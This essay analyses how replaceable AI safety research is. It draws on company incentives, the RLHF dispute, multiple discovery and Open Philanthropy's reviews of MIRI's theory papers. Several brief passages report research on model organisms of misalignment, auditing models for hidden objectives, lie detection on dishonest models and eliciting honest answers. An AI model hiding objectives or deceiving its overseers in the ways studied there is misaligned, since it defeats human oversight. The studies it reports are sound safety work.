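On a crowded safety topic, a researcher may be competing with a team at an AI company that has far more money and computing power. How soon that team would do the work depends partly on whether the company needs the result to sell or release a model.

Training current models to behave well is the clearest example of commercially driven work. More than 500 people work on it, and Arb Research lists it as funded by "most of the industry". An outsider has a better chance of making a difference in unlearning, which tries to remove dangerous knowledge from a trained model. An estimated 10 to 50 people work on that, with funding from philanthropic foundations and government institutes as well as companies.

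Companies also pay for safety work that protects their reputation. Richard Ngo's history, *What just happened?*, traces OpenAI's early work of this kind to users getting GPT-2, one of its first language models, to write pornography. A later team built guardrails and monitoring for the company's products. Ngo suggests calling the whole area "product safety", or less charitably "brand safety".

Law gives companies another reason to do this work. All five companies in Arb Research's comparison have obligations under SB 53, a California law on advanced AI, and four have them under at least part of the European Union's code of practice. OpenAI now puts much of its public safety work into system cards, the long documents it publishes with new models. If a company will have to run the mathematician's experiment before its next release anyway, λ is high.

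Scores on some safety benchmarks improve even when nobody works on them. The 2024 paper *Safetywashing*, by Ren and colleagues, compared dozens of models' scores on safety benchmarks with their general capabilities. Many of the benchmarks correlated strongly with general capability and with the amount of computation used in training. On such a benchmark, the next, larger model is likely to score higher without the mathematician's work. Before she starts, she can check for this by plotting benchmark scores against general capability for existing models. A strong correlation wouldn't prove that her particular method would emerge without her, but it would mean that a higher score next year is no evidence that she helped.

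Supervising models on tasks that people struggle to check is a middle case. Companies want to do this because it would let them train models on harder work. Ngo thinks the lack of such supervision may be the next big obstacle to making models more capable. He expects most of the research to produce good enough training data for current models, but not methods that can reliably supervise much more capable ones. If he's right, companies will soon produce that data whatever the mathematician decides, so she should judge the project by how much it helps people reliably supervise the more capable models.

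Companies have the least commercial reason to do work that would be useful only for systems nobody has built, or that would show that their own safety methods are inadequate. But incentives don't fully predict what companies publish. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) sorted 80 papers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI by topic. It identified three areas where the companies had published little and predicted that their incentives to work on these wouldn't improve much. One was model organisms of misalignment, which are models that researchers deliberately train to behave badly so they can study them.

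Within about a year, Anthropic had published work of this kind. Its 2025 outputs in Arb Research's survey include tests of lie detection on a varied set of dishonest models. The survey's companion website lists *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, whose authors include Cunningham and Bricken, who each led one of the two competing papers from 2023.

A likely explanation is that researchers at these companies have a good deal of freedom. Arb Research quotes Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, as saying that he very rarely gets to decide what anybody works on, because researchers choose for themselves. Someone estimating λ for a company therefore has to consider who works there and what they care about, as well as what the company can sell.

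There are few such people. Safety teams make up less than 5% of staff at each of the five companies in the survey. xAI's safety teams nominally concentrate on misuse, and according to the survey, Chinese companies often don't attempt even ordinary safeguards. People who say "the companies" will soon do a piece of non-commercial safety work usually mean a few teams at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. A change of management could quickly lower λ for everything those teams do.

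### Results that stay inside a company

A company may already have the result that an outsider is working towards. Ngo's history gives an example from capabilities research. Around 2018 Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI and now chief executive of Anthropic, wrote a long internal document arguing that AI would keep improving mainly through more computation. He never released it. Ngo thinks the closest public equivalents are essays by Rich Sutton and the pseudonymous writer Gwern.

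Researchers also take unpublished knowledge with them when they change labs. Ngo quotes the journalist Sebastian Mallaby on Geoffrey Irving, who left OpenAI for DeepMind knowing that OpenAI had built unreleased models more than ten times larger than GPT-2. Irving couldn't say so, but he told his new colleagues they needed to raise their game, so DeepMind could act on a result the public hadn't seen.

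The mathematician therefore needs more than one λ. Suppose a company found her result last year and kept it to itself. If that company is the only one that needs the result, she gains nothing by finding it again. If other companies, regulators and academics need it too, they are still waiting for someone to publish it, and she may save them several years by publishing it herself. She should estimate how soon the people who would use the result will have it.

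Crowding may make the secrecy worse. Across the three fields that Hong and Walsh compared, the share of scientists who didn't feel safe discussing current work with everyone doing similar research rose from 49% in 1966 to 72% in 1998. In the later survey, fear of being scooped was the strongest predictor of secrecy. Scientists with industry funding were also more secretive, though not significantly so once Hong and Walsh filled in missing answers, and those who collaborated with industry researchers were, if anything, more open. If the same holds in AI safety, crowding leads people to hide their work, so more of them unknowingly duplicate each other's.

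### The dispute over human feedback

The longest-running argument about replaceability in AI safety is about reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare a model's answers, and a second model learns to predict which answers they prefer. Developers then train the first model to produce answers that the second one scores highly. Researchers who wanted to make AI safer did much of the early work on this method, which companies later used to help turn language models into popular chatbots.

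Paul Christiano, one of those researchers, has defended the work partly by arguing that it changed less than critics think. *What just happened?* reports his argument that ChatGPT would have had a very similar effect if OpenAI had used only ordinary supervised learning, training it to imitate good dialogues. He also argued that holding back would have caused problems later, because people would have underestimated AI for longer, investment would have arrived later and in a greater rush, and progress would then have been more abrupt.

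Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, disputed this defence, and Ngo sides with him. Ngo's main evidence is an OpenAI report on InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT trained with human feedback. Raters preferred the answers of a version with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) to those of a GPT-3 model more than a hundred times larger. Ngo also points to Sydney, an early version of Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which he says had no training on human feedback and produced "fairly unhinged" answers.

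The InstructGPT comparison may be weaker than it looks. Christiano's claim was about supervised learning as a substitute, so the comparison tests it only if the larger model had supervised training. Ngo quotes OpenAI as writing only "GPT-3", and adds in brackets that the model had been through supervised fine-tuning. If it was the original GPT-3, the comparison shows that human feedback is better than doing nothing, which Christiano never denied. Sydney fits both accounts, since Microsoft launched the chatbot without the method, as Christiano would expect, and it behaved badly enough to support Ngo.

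All this evidence is about how much human feedback improved chatbots, not whether someone else would soon have developed it. On that second question, the obvious evidence favours Christiano. OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic all applied the method to language models within a few years, which looks like a high λ.

Ngo's history gives a reason to doubt that reading, because the three companies drew on the same small circle of people. Amodei pushed to scale up language models at OpenAI and then left to lead Anthropic. Jan Leike moved from DeepMind to OpenAI in 2021. DeepMind paid relatively little attention to OpenAI's first language models until Irving arrived. He helped start DeepMind's first large language model and then led its work on a chatbot trained with human feedback. Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, later said of the chatbot project, "I thought it wouldn't work because just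 using RL [reinforcement learning] seemed too easy". Without the safety researchers, DeepMind might have taken much longer to do this work.

Ngo also criticizes the argument about later, faster progress. On the simplest view, doing something earlier lets people do more afterwards. The argument works only if some other limit would have held progress back anyway, and Ngo says safety researchers kept assuming such a limit while finding reasons to speed up each possible one. He calls this a "bottleneck of the gaps". He describes the habit fairly, but this doesn't show that late starters never catch up. When they do, an early lead shrinks before the deadline, which reduces the expected gain from a crowded safety experiment.

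The history of human feedback helps most in deciding whom to count as a rival. If Irving alone had stayed out of the field, Christiano, Leike and Amodei would still have been working on it, but if the whole circle had stayed out, most of the apparent rivals would have been absent too. The mathematician is in Irving's position. Every other group studying emergent misalignment will carry on if she turns down the job, so she can count them all as rivals. A funder that pays for half of those groups can't count that half when it decides whether to leave the topic. It has to ask how soon the other half would do the same work, and whether they would have started at all without the groups it funds.

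## Whether conceptual agendas avoid duplication

The rival arrival rate of 0.1 per year used for the mathematician's theory in the earlier examples was only a guess. Nobody has counted races between theorists the way Hill and Stein counted them between structural biologists. The available evidence comes from individual cases, some in the history of science and a few in AI safety.

### The case for a low arrival rate

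In 2024 the alignment researcher John Wentworth asked LessWrong readers to help him list discoveries that nobody else was close to making. He argued that a researcher who wants a high counterfactual impact should study these rather than multiple discoveries, which two or more people made independently and which Wikipedia already lists. His first example was Claude Shannon's information theory, the mathematics of how much information a channel such as a telephone line can carry. The closest earlier work he knew of was 20 years older and had none of the core ideas. He also suggested special relativity, penicillin and Pasteur's work on germs.

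One of the many additions, logical induction, came from AI safety theory. It is Scott Garrabrant's method for assigning sensible probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or refuted. The reader who suggested adding it had at first assumed that no such method could exist, and judged from the earlier literature that nobody else had been close to finding one. Another reader suggested singular learning theory, a branch of statistics that some safety researchers apply to neural networks.

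Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group known for its theoretical work, says that strong alignment researchers don't "stack", because each one starts a new direction and doesn't speed up the others. In his toy model, each of these researchers would succeed after 30 years on their own path, so 200 of them would finish no sooner than one. He thinks this happens because the space of possible approaches is very large and few people have an intuition to guide them through it.

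One reply offered a different model, in which most directions fail but nobody knows which ones will until someone tries them. More researchers do help in this model. If each direction has a 5% chance of working, trying ten gives a 40% chance that at least one works, and trying twenty gives a 64% chance. Researchers rarely duplicate each other in either model.

An unsettled field could easily produce this pattern. Suppose the mathematician has to decide how to represent an AI system, its goals and the people correcting it before she can state a theorem about systems that accept correction. With five options for each, there are 125 combinations. If ten other theorists choose at random, there is only an 8% chance that any of them matches all three of her choices. In a settled field, researchers take these choices from the textbook, so they all face the same next question.

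Theorists don't choose their agendas at random, so having many possible agendas protects a theorist from duplication only if the others think differently from her. Suppose she makes three choices in setting her agenda, and ten other theorists who read the same forum posts each agree with her on each choice half the time. If these agreements are independent, there is a 74% chance that at least one of the ten matches her on all three.

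### Why singular discoveries are hard to verify

A commenter called DirectedEvolution pointed out a problem with Wentworth's list. Once somebody publishes a result, rivals who were a year away from it stop working on it, so the historical record shows a single discoverer. Shannon and Einstein may have worked in fields that were ready for their ideas and been well enough connected to publish first.

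The sociologist Robert Merton had gone further in 1961, hypothesizing that "all scientific discoveries are in principle multiples" (quoted in *Classics in Historiography of Science*). The historian John Hedley Brooke summarized this as the view that singular discoveries are "merely forestalled multiples". Merton based his argument partly on how much scientists worry about priority. That worry is weak evidence, since structural biologists overestimated their chance of getting scooped about ninefold.

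Rival work can go unpublished, though. Another commenter under Wentworth's question posted a rough draft from 2016 about how common expanding alien civilisations might be. He never finished it because he felt the result wasn't significant enough. In 2021, Robin Hanson and three colleagues submitted a much more detailed paper on the subject.

Neglected discoveries provide a better test, because rivals who haven't heard of a result have no reason to stop looking for it. DirectedEvolution gave the example of Gregor Mendel, who published his laws of inheritance in 1866. Biologists ignored them until 1900, when several botanists reached similar results. The physicist Henry Cavendish left many discoveries unpublished, and others later rediscovered them.

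These cases show that the discoveries didn't depend on one person, but they don't show that rivals were close behind. Mendel was 34 years ahead, so with a deadline five years away he would have had no competition. Rivals also didn't arrive at a constant rate. Almost none appeared for three decades, and then several people found his laws at nearly the same time. DirectedEvolution still doubts that Mendel had much counterfactual impact, but that is because hardly anyone used his laws before others rediscovered them.

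Sometimes nobody else does the same work for years. The French mathematician Évariste Galois died in 1832, and his main work on equations helped to start group theory only after it was published in 1846. If λ had been 0.2 per year, there would have been only a 6% chance that no rival would do the same work in those 14 years.

### How singular Shannon was

Wentworth's lead example has had more scrutiny than most. Shannon's best-known formula gives the greatest rate, in bits per second, at which a channel with a common kind of random noise can carry information reliably:

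> C = W log₂(1 + P/N)

W is the range of frequencies the channel can carry, P is the power of the signal and N is the power of the noise. Shannon published the formula in 1948. Rioul and Magossi (2014), in *On Shannon's Formula and Hartley's Rule*, collected the evidence that others had found it too. Shannon wrote that Norbert Wiener, William Tuller and H. Sullivan had independently developed similar formulas with somewhat different interpretations. Carmin.tv's *Shannon 100*, a summary of a talk on this history, puts the number of other authors that year at seven or more. The French engineer Jacques Laplume was the first of them to publish.

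Tuller said he had just completed his basic work in the spring of 1946, when he learned of Shannon's. He argued that a receiver can tell two signal levels apart only if they differ by at least the noise, so a signal of amplitude S with noise of amplitude n has 1 + S/n distinguishable levels. The channel can carry 2W levels per second, so its rate is 2W log₂(1 + S/n).

Power is proportional to the square of amplitude, so one can compare the two formulas. For a telephone line with a bandwidth of 3,000 hertz and a signal 1,000 times as powerful as the noise, Tuller's formula gives about 30,200 bits per second and Shannon's gives 29,900. But when the signal and noise are equally strong, Tuller's figure is twice Shannon's.

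The rivals were also less independent than their number suggests. In the I'MTech article *Claude Shannon, a legacy transcending digital technology*, Rioul said that some of the other results were inaccurate and some drew on Shannon's earlier work. Everyone except Laplume moved in the same circles.

Shannon also proved, as Tuller's argument does not, that suitable coding can make errors as rare as the sender likes at any rate below C, and that no coding can do this above C. Without Shannon, engineers would still have had a rough estimate of a line's capacity in 1948, but they might have waited much longer for that theorem. This may explain why experts disagree about whether Shannon's work was ahead of its time. Rioul and Magossi quote Lars Lundheim, who called the formula a concept "whose time had come". They also quote Robert McEliece, who thought the opposite about the theory as a whole,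 because even specialists couldn't at first see what Shannon's results meant.

### Duplicated problems and proposals in AI safety

It therefore matters which part of a theory somebody else would have produced. A problem statement describes what needs solving, a framework provides the definitions and objects for working on it, and a theorem is a result proved within the framework.

Richard Ngo has described duplicating a problem statement. After a conversation with Soares, he wrote about what he called the "target loading problem". He later judged it roughly equivalent to inner alignment, the problem of making sure a trained AI system pursues the goal its developers trained it for. Ngo worded his version to avoid having to define an "inner optimiser", a part of the system that pursues goals of its own, as the more common version requires. He eventually switched to the common version, and credits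 the paper behind it with giving him better terminology. Without that paper, people would probably still have discussed the problem, but less clearly.

Proposed solutions can converge when a problem is stated publicly and precisely. In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) ran a contest on eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), or getting an AI model to answer questions honestly when it knows the answers. ARC's *Prizes for ELK proposals* told entrants that there was a large space of possible training strategies and that many people could contribute. The contest received 197 proposals, and 56 of them won prizes or honourable mentions worth $274,000 in total. Several proposals contained ideas new to the organisers, but most explored approaches ARC had already considered, and it admitted that it had "underestimated how much convergence there would be".

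All the entrants were responding to the same technical report, so they had accepted its framing of the problem. The contest is therefore weak evidence about how often theorists who pose their own questions duplicate each other's work. It does suggest that the mathematician would face more rivals if she worked on someone else's well-publicised open problem.

Whole proposals can also overlap. *What just happened?* describes three proposals from around 2018 as "maybe-probably-equivalent". All three were ways to supervise AI systems stronger than their supervisors:

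- In iterated amplification, which Paul Christiano proposed, a person breaks a hard task into smaller ones that weaker AI systems can solve separately. Developers use the combined answers to train a stronger system, and repeat the process.
- In debate, which Geoffrey Irving proposed, AI systems argue in front of a human judge.
- In recursive reward modelling, which Jan Leike proposed, a weaker AI system helps a person give feedback on a stronger one.

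The proposals aren't equivalent in every respect. *Superalignment with Dynamic Human Values* (2025) explains that debate assumes it is easier to convince a judge with true arguments than with false ones, while amplification assumes that people can safely break up complex tasks. Either assumption could fail while the other held. Hubinger's *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) also assesses them separately. But if Irving had never thought of debate, the field would still have had two other plans for much the same purpose.

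The three proposals weren't independent. Christiano and Irving were colleagues at OpenAI, and Leike's team, then at DeepMind, thanked both of them for detailed feedback in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018). As with human feedback, others in the circle were doing work similar to each man's, but perhaps nobody outside it was.

### Program equilibrium

The best-documented case of repeated invention in this area comes from game theory. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. In one version, each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the other gets nothing. Each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, so both defect and get 1.

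Now suppose each player submits a computer program to play for them, and the programs can read each other's code before choosing. One possible program cooperates if the other's code is identical to its own, and defects otherwise. If both players submit this program, each gets 3. If one player submits anything else, the other player's program defects and the player who switched gets at most 1, so neither has a reason to switch.

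According to *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022), Preston McAfee published this solution in 1984 and J. V. Howard published it in 1988. Ariel Rubinstein presented it again in 1998, as did Tennenholtz in *Program Equilibrium* (2004), which gave the idea its name.

Members of LessWrong then worked on the same idea, which they called quining cooperation. The forum post *AI cooperation is already studied in academia as "program equilibrium"* reports that its writer and Patrick LaVictoire, a mathematician who helped him, had both searched for earlier work without success. Neither knew the right keywords, and the writer eventually found Tennenholtz's paper while looking for something else. Even *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, published in 2016, 32 years after McAfee's work, named Tennenholtz as the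 first to study the game.

A small group with its own vocabulary is especially likely to repeat old work in this way. The mathematician's theory may contain results that somebody published decades ago in another field, even if few people work on competing theories today.

If the four academic versions were independent, three rivals arrived in the 20 years after McAfee, which suggests an arrival rate λ of roughly 0.15 per year (95% range about 0.03 to 0.36). With a five-year deadline, the first inventor would bring the idea forward by about 3.5 years (range 2.3 to 4.6). So an idea invented at least four times was still about as uncrowded as the mathematician's theory.

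McAfee's paper probably gained much less than that in practice, because later researchers overlooked it. Tennenholtz repeated an old theorem but supplied a framework that other people used. In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014) credit his version with leading to several new results in game theory.

### A theorem that nobody seems to have duplicated

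The program that recognises copies of itself is fragile. If someone adds a comment to one copy's code, the two copies no longer match and defect against each other. Vladimir Slepnev studied a more flexible program, which cooperates if it can prove mathematically that its opponent will cooperate. It isn't obvious what happens when two of these programs meet, since each is looking for a proof about what the other will do.

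Slepnev proved that the two programs cooperate. Barasz and colleagues published his proof, which uses a result in logic called Löb's theorem. The theorem says that if a formal system can prove "if P is provable, then P is true" for some statement P, it can also prove P. Let P be the statement that the two programs cooperate. Each program cooperates if it finds a proof that the other will, so the system can prove that if P is provable, then P is true. By Löb's theorem, the system can then prove P, so both programs find a proof and cooperate.

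The forum poster believed academics hadn't discovered this, though he admitted he might be wrong. In 2022, Oesterheld still traced the idea to Slepnev. But the result had been public for years by then, so DirectedEvolution's objection applies, and the lack of a second discoverer is only weak evidence of a low λ.

In 2019 Oesterheld proposed a different route to the same goal. His program cooperates outright with a small probability ε, and otherwise runs its opponent's program and copies the result. When two such programs play each other, each run starts another until one cooperates outright, and every earlier run copies it. With ε at 10%, this takes ten runs on average. The method doesn't need Löb's theorem, and Oesterheld later showed that his program and Slepnev's cooperate with each other.

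Game theorists might therefore have had a robust way for programs to cooperate by 2019 even if Slepnev had done something else, although Oesterheld was extending a line of work that Slepnev had helped to start. The mathematician should likewise ask how soon anyone else would produce something that serves the same purpose as her theorem. Suppose λ is 0.02 for the theorem itself and 0.15 for anything that would serve the same purpose. With a five-year deadline, she gains about 3.5 years, rather than the 4.8 she would calculate from the theorem alone.

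### What neglect says about quality

Other researchers may also have left an idea alone because it is bad. Suppose 20 of 100 research ideas are promising, and other people take up 70% of the promising ones and 20% of the rest. They then have 14 promising ideas and 16 unpromising ones, leaving 6 promising and 64 unpromising. If the mathematician picks one of the remaining ideas, the chance that it is promising is 6 in 70, or about 9%, compared with 14 in 30, or 47%, for an idea that others took up.

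This can cancel the advantage of having few rivals. Assume that promising ideas always succeed and the others never do, with λ = 2 for ideas that others have taken up and 0.1 for neglected ones. With a five-year deadline, a neglected idea has an expected gain of 0.34 years and a popular one 0.23. With a two-year deadline, the neglected idea's expected gain falls to 0.16 years, while the popular one's stays at 0.23. The gains are equal when the deadline is a little over three years away.

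However, the inference depends on people having looked at the idea. Suppose they look at only a tenth of all ideas and judge those as before, so they take up 7% of all promising ideas and 2% of the rest. A neglected idea then has a 19% chance of being promising, close to the original 20%. An open problem may have stayed unsolved for ten years because it is very hard, or because only three people worked on it part-time.

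The inference also fails if people choose projects for reasons other than quality. A researcher who needs a publication within the year may pass over a good theory because it would take five years to develop. If people take up 30% of promising ideas and 30% of the rest, neglect is not evidence about quality, and a neglected idea still has a 20% chance of being promising. If rewards favour worse ideas, so that people take up 20% of the promising ones and 40% of the others, that chance rises to 25%.

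There is some anecdotal evidence of this in AI safety. The commenter who replied to Soares with a different model had found that most people they talked to had their own research intuitions, but thought they had to fit somebody else's idea of AI safety research to get paid. The commenter thought this was true for anyone without exceptional communication skills or connections.

Experts can also look at a good idea and reject it. In the 1940s Barbara McClintock found evidence in corn plants that some genetic elements move around the chromosomes. Geneticists mostly dismissed her interpretation until molecular biologists confirmed it in the 1960s and 1970s. The calculation already allows for cases like hers, because it assumes experts miss 6 of the 20 promising ideas. The mathematician would need some reason to think her own theory is one of those 6 rather than one of the 64.

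She could ask ten people who could work on the theory why they don't. If most have never heard of it, she has learned very little about its quality. If four of them each spent a few months on it and got stuck at the same step, she should find out whether she can get past that step before committing five years to the rest.

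## How conceptual results are checked and used

If the mathematician gets past the step where others got stuck and proves her theorem, she will probably be the first to do so. But she still has to find out whether it applies to real AI systems, and somebody has to use it before it can change anything.

A question about π shows how many stages lie between an idea and its use. Nobody has calculated the 10^100th digit of π. Most people would give it a one-in-ten chance of being a 7, but in ordinary probability theory the chance has to be 0 or 1, because the definition of π already fixes the digit. An AI system that reasons about long computations would often face this problem, so the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) wanted a theory of how such a system should assign probabilities.

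| Stage | In this example | Who can check it | How it can fail |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Informal idea | A reasoner needs sensible odds on facts it has had no time to compute | Anyone who has thought hard about the problem | The problem is confused or never comes up |
| Definition | A list of properties that the odds should have | Specialists in logic and probability | The properties miss the point of the idea |
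| Theorem | Some algorithm has all these properties | Any expert who will read the proof, or proof-checking software | The proof has a gap |
| Bridging assumption | Real AI systems will reason in ways the theorem helps to describe | Nobody completely, until those systems exist | Real systems work differently |
| Use | Developers design or test a system with the theory's help | Anyone who can see what developers do | The method is too slow or too late, or developers have never heard of it |

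A proof can settle only the theorem. Suppose the definition has a 50% chance of capturing the idea, the proof a 95% chance of being correct, the bridging assumption a 20% chance of being true, and the result a 50% chance of being used if all of that holds. The chance that all four hold is then just under 5%. If software verified every line of the proof, which AI agents may soon make routine, the chance would rise to 5%. Doubling the chance that the bridging assumption is true would double the total.

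### What reviewers found in MIRI's papers

In 2016 the grant-maker Open Philanthropy tried to check MIRI's work at every stage before deciding how much money to give it. The work was part of MIRI's agent foundations agenda, which sought a mathematical account of how an ideal agent would reason and make decisions. MIRI submitted five results from the previous 18 months that it considered especially good. One was an unfinished draft by Kosoy, who later developed the theory our mathematician may work on.

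Four technical advisers, including Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, took part in Open Philanthropy's evaluation, and two of them reviewed each of the four papers. Open Philanthropy also commissioned reviews from seven computer science professors and a graduate student. Daniel Dewey, one of its programme officers, spent about 100 hours trying to understand the agenda. The staff and advisers then met for a day to compare views.

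They concluded that MIRI had made fairly limited progress and that the agenda had little potential to reduce AI risk compared with other research they might fund. They called the second judgement especially tentative. The papers together seemed to them comparable to what an intelligent, unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years.

Open Philanthropy published reviews of three of the papers in *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI’s Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016). Each shows a problem at a different stage.

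One paper addressed how to predict the results of computations when the answers arrive after longer and longer delays. An outside reviewer found several faults in the main proof and wrote that the result was therefore not established, though the proof could probably be repaired with considerable effort. In *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project’s Anonymized Reviews*, MIRI's director, Soares (2016), admitted that the proof was "a bit lax", and his colleague Jessica Taylor published clarifications. The reviewer could find the faults without sharing MIRI's view of AI, which is how checking a theorem should work.

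Another paper, *Inductive Coherence*, was about probabilities for mathematical statements, as in the π example. A reviewer thought its theorems were correct but saw no reason to think its definition listed the right properties. The algorithm's running time also grew double-exponentially. For example, an algorithm that takes 2^(2^n) steps needs about 4 billion steps when n is 5, and a number with more than 300 digits when n is 10. Soares replied that MIRI wasn't looking for a practical algorithm. The best existing theories of ideal prediction describe methods that no computer could carry out, so a method that a computer could run in principle was progress.

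The remaining paper described hypothetical software that installs a new version of itself only after proving the new version safe. Gödel's theorems make this hard, because a consistent logical system of this kind can't prove its own consistency. The paper's solution was a tower of n levels, where each version can check the next but leaves it with one level fewer. The paper's outside reviewer called it an important milestone, but noted that nobody had tried the method on an actual self-updating program.

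The main doubt here concerned the bridging assumption. One adviser expected advanced AI systems to reason mostly by rules of thumb and use logic only when it helps, so problems about proof would hardly affect them. Soares agreed that such systems almost certainly wouldn't be based on logic, but argued that a rule of thumb won't work well if it approximates a method that fails even in theory. Reading the paper more carefully could not settle this disagreement.

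Both advisers doubted the paper's assumptions, but they disagreed about how much this should count against it. One rated the paper less promising than usual for safety research. The other thought that if the assumptions were true, the case for the work was stronger than for most rival proposals, and rated it about typical.

Open Philanthropy also asked the reviewers how hard it would be for someone else to get similar results, and their answers are rare evidence about replaceability. The reviewer of the self-updating software guessed that about 20 people in the world had the background to start such a project immediately. One reviewer of the paper on delays thought a suitable postdoc or junior professor could reproduce the results in a couple of weeks, then write up a correct argument in another month or two. The other thought a competent graduate student would need "a day or two".

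These are estimates of how long a rival would take after starting, but the rival arrival rate also depends on whether anyone would start. A result that takes two days to derive can still go undiscovered for 20 years because nobody cares about the question. Soares described MIRI's strategy as looking for easy results where other computer scientists had no reason to look, because their established methods didn't suit the questions.

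### What MIRI predicted about the reviews

Before the outside reviews began, Soares wrote down how he expected them to turn out. The table compares his forecasts with what the reviewers said.

| Paper | Bad | Middling | Good | Outside reviews |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *Inductive Coherence* | 20% | 60% | 20% | Neither reviewer was impressed |
| Predictions with delays | 35% | 57% | 8% | One found faults in the proof, and one thought it added very little |
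| Self-updating software | 25% | 65% | 10% | The only reviewer was enthusiastic |
| Kosoy's draft | 40% | 35% | 25% | Very mixed, counting the advisers' reviews |

He judged the general mood well. He was too pessimistic about the paper on self-updating software, which he thought most readers wouldn't understand, and he doubted that anyone would find serious technical flaws. His written forecasts made it possible to tell what he got right from what he got wrong.

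The forecasts don't show whether MIRI was making progress. According to Open Philanthropy, MIRI predicted that reviewers probably wouldn't be impressed without much more discussion, whether or not it had made substantial progress. If good and bad theory are equally likely to get a poor review, a poor review isn't evidence either way.

A good theory should probably convince at least some qualified readers. Suppose a valuable theory impresses a reviewer 40% of the time and a worthless one 10% of the time. If the theory starts with a 50% chance of being valuable, one poor review lowers that to 40% and one enthusiastic review raises it to 80%. When a field is hard to judge, a rare enthusiastic review can count for more than several poor ones.

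Open Philanthropy granted MIRI $500,000 rather than $1.5 million a year for two years, which would have paid for four to six more researchers. MIRI (2016) still described the award as its largest grant to date. Open Philanthropy reasoned, in part, that if the research was better than it looked, traditional funders were especially unlikely to pay for it, so its own money would make more difference there than on most other projects.

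### Logical induction and the end of the programme

The fifth result MIRI submitted was logical induction, Garrabrant's solution to problems like the one about π. It was still secret, so no outside reviewer saw it.

Garrabrant's logical induction method treats probabilities as market prices. Each day it sets prices between 0 and 1 for shares in mathematical statements. A share pays 1 if the statement turns out to be true and nothing if false. Garrabrant requires that no trader who uses a reasonably fast program can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited loss.

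If shares in "this digit of π is a 7" kept selling for much more than 0.1, a trader could make a steady profit by selling them for digit after digit. Prices must not allow such profits, so if no fast program can predict the digits, the price has to settle at about 0.1. The same condition keeps prices logically consistent. If a share in a statement and a share in its negation together cost more than 1, a trader could sell both, pay out exactly 1 and keep the difference.

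This also explains why MIRI cared about two papers that had not interested the reviewers. The method in *Inductive Coherence* respected the logical relations between statements, and the method in the paper on delays learned from patterns such as the frequency of digits. Soares thought neither was very interesting alone, but he was interested that the obvious ways of achieving the two aims conflicted and that logical induction achieved both.

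A highly regarded machine learning researcher then reviewed logical induction very positively. Largely because of that review, Open Philanthropy (2017) gave MIRI $3.75 million over three years, about half its budget for each year. Open Philanthropy was still sceptical, given its advisers' opinions on balance, but it now saw a much stronger case that MIRI's research had a real chance of being extremely valuable.

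One enthusiastic review is weaker evidence if the funder had to search for it. With the made-up numbers above, ten reviewers of a worthless theory would include at least one enthusiast 65% of the time. Open Philanthropy said it had previously found nobody similarly qualified who was as excited. But it said it trusted this reviewer for reasons that didn't depend on the verdict, namely that the reviewer cared about AI safety and was already regarded as outstanding.

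The review mainly strengthened the case for the mathematics. Logical induction guarantees good prices only in the long run, with no date by which they must be good. One of Open Philanthropy's advisers had already raised this objection to *Inductive Coherence*. A system could meet the definition and still be certain today of something it hadn't proved, as long as it eventually corrected itself, so meeting the definition isn't enough for an AI system that has to act today.

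The advisers also strongly agreed that MIRI's agenda was especially unlikely to help if deep learning, the training of large neural networks, produced transformative AI within 20 years. Ten years later, the most capable AI systems are all built with deep learning. MIRI has given up hope of finishing this research in time and now works mainly on policy and public communication. Some of its former researchers and others have continued the theoretical work elsewhere.

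### Why outsiders doubted the link to real systems

In *My current thoughts on MIRI's "highly reliable agent design" work*, Dewey (2017) explained in detail why he doubted the bridging assumption. "Highly reliable agent design" was another name for most of the agent foundations agenda. Dewey agreed with MIRI that existing theories of ideal reasoning were unsatisfactory and that some mistakes in designing an advanced AI system could be catastrophic. But he knew of no case where a complete mathematical description of ideal reasoning had helped anyone fix or design a real AI system.

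His main example was AIXI, a formal description of an ideal agent with unlimited computing power. Two accomplished machine learning researchers had told him that AIXI inspired their work, which is a kind of use. But MIRI was making a much stronger claim, that developers who lacked this sort of understanding would probably make enough mistakes to cause a catastrophe.

Dewey gave the theory about a 25% chance of applying to early advanced AI. He estimated a 20% chance that a mature version would significantly help researchers build aligned systems if they had little other alignment research to use. He lowered his final estimate to about 10% because he expected other research to solve much of the problem. He also warned that some of his judgements were very likely miscalibrated.

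Dewey took the lack of interest among AI researchers as further evidence against MIRI's agenda. He mostly rejected the possible defence that outsiders ignored MIRI because it wrote in an unfamiliar style and stayed away from universities, because the reviewers had generally summarised the papers accurately and had praised the one on self-updating software. He did find a counterexample in philosophy, where the profession had largely ignored MIRI's work on decision theory, but a few philosophers who had seriously studied it thought highly of it.

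MIRI's isolation was still a problem. Open Philanthropy worried about MIRI's limited contact with universities, its staff's lack of experience with machine learning, and an undiplomatic style that put mainstream researchers off the whole subject. A researcher MIRI once supported later praised its solid contributions but called it something of an echo chamber, too proud to engage properly with earlier research.

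The reviews contain an example of that last fault. One reviewer of the paper on delays listed a good deal of earlier work and said MIRI had partly misdescribed it. Soares answered that MIRI cared about details that the standard approach leaves out, but accepted that its notation was stranger than it needed to be. (The other reviewer of the same paper knew of nobody else who had studied unlimited delays, so even specialists can miss each other's work.)

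### Stating a problem clearly

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a senior researcher at MIRI, thought that judging the theorems would miss most of the value. In comments that Soares published with his own replies, Yudkowsky argued that people benefit mainly from seeing problems stated clearly enough to recognise that they are unsolved.

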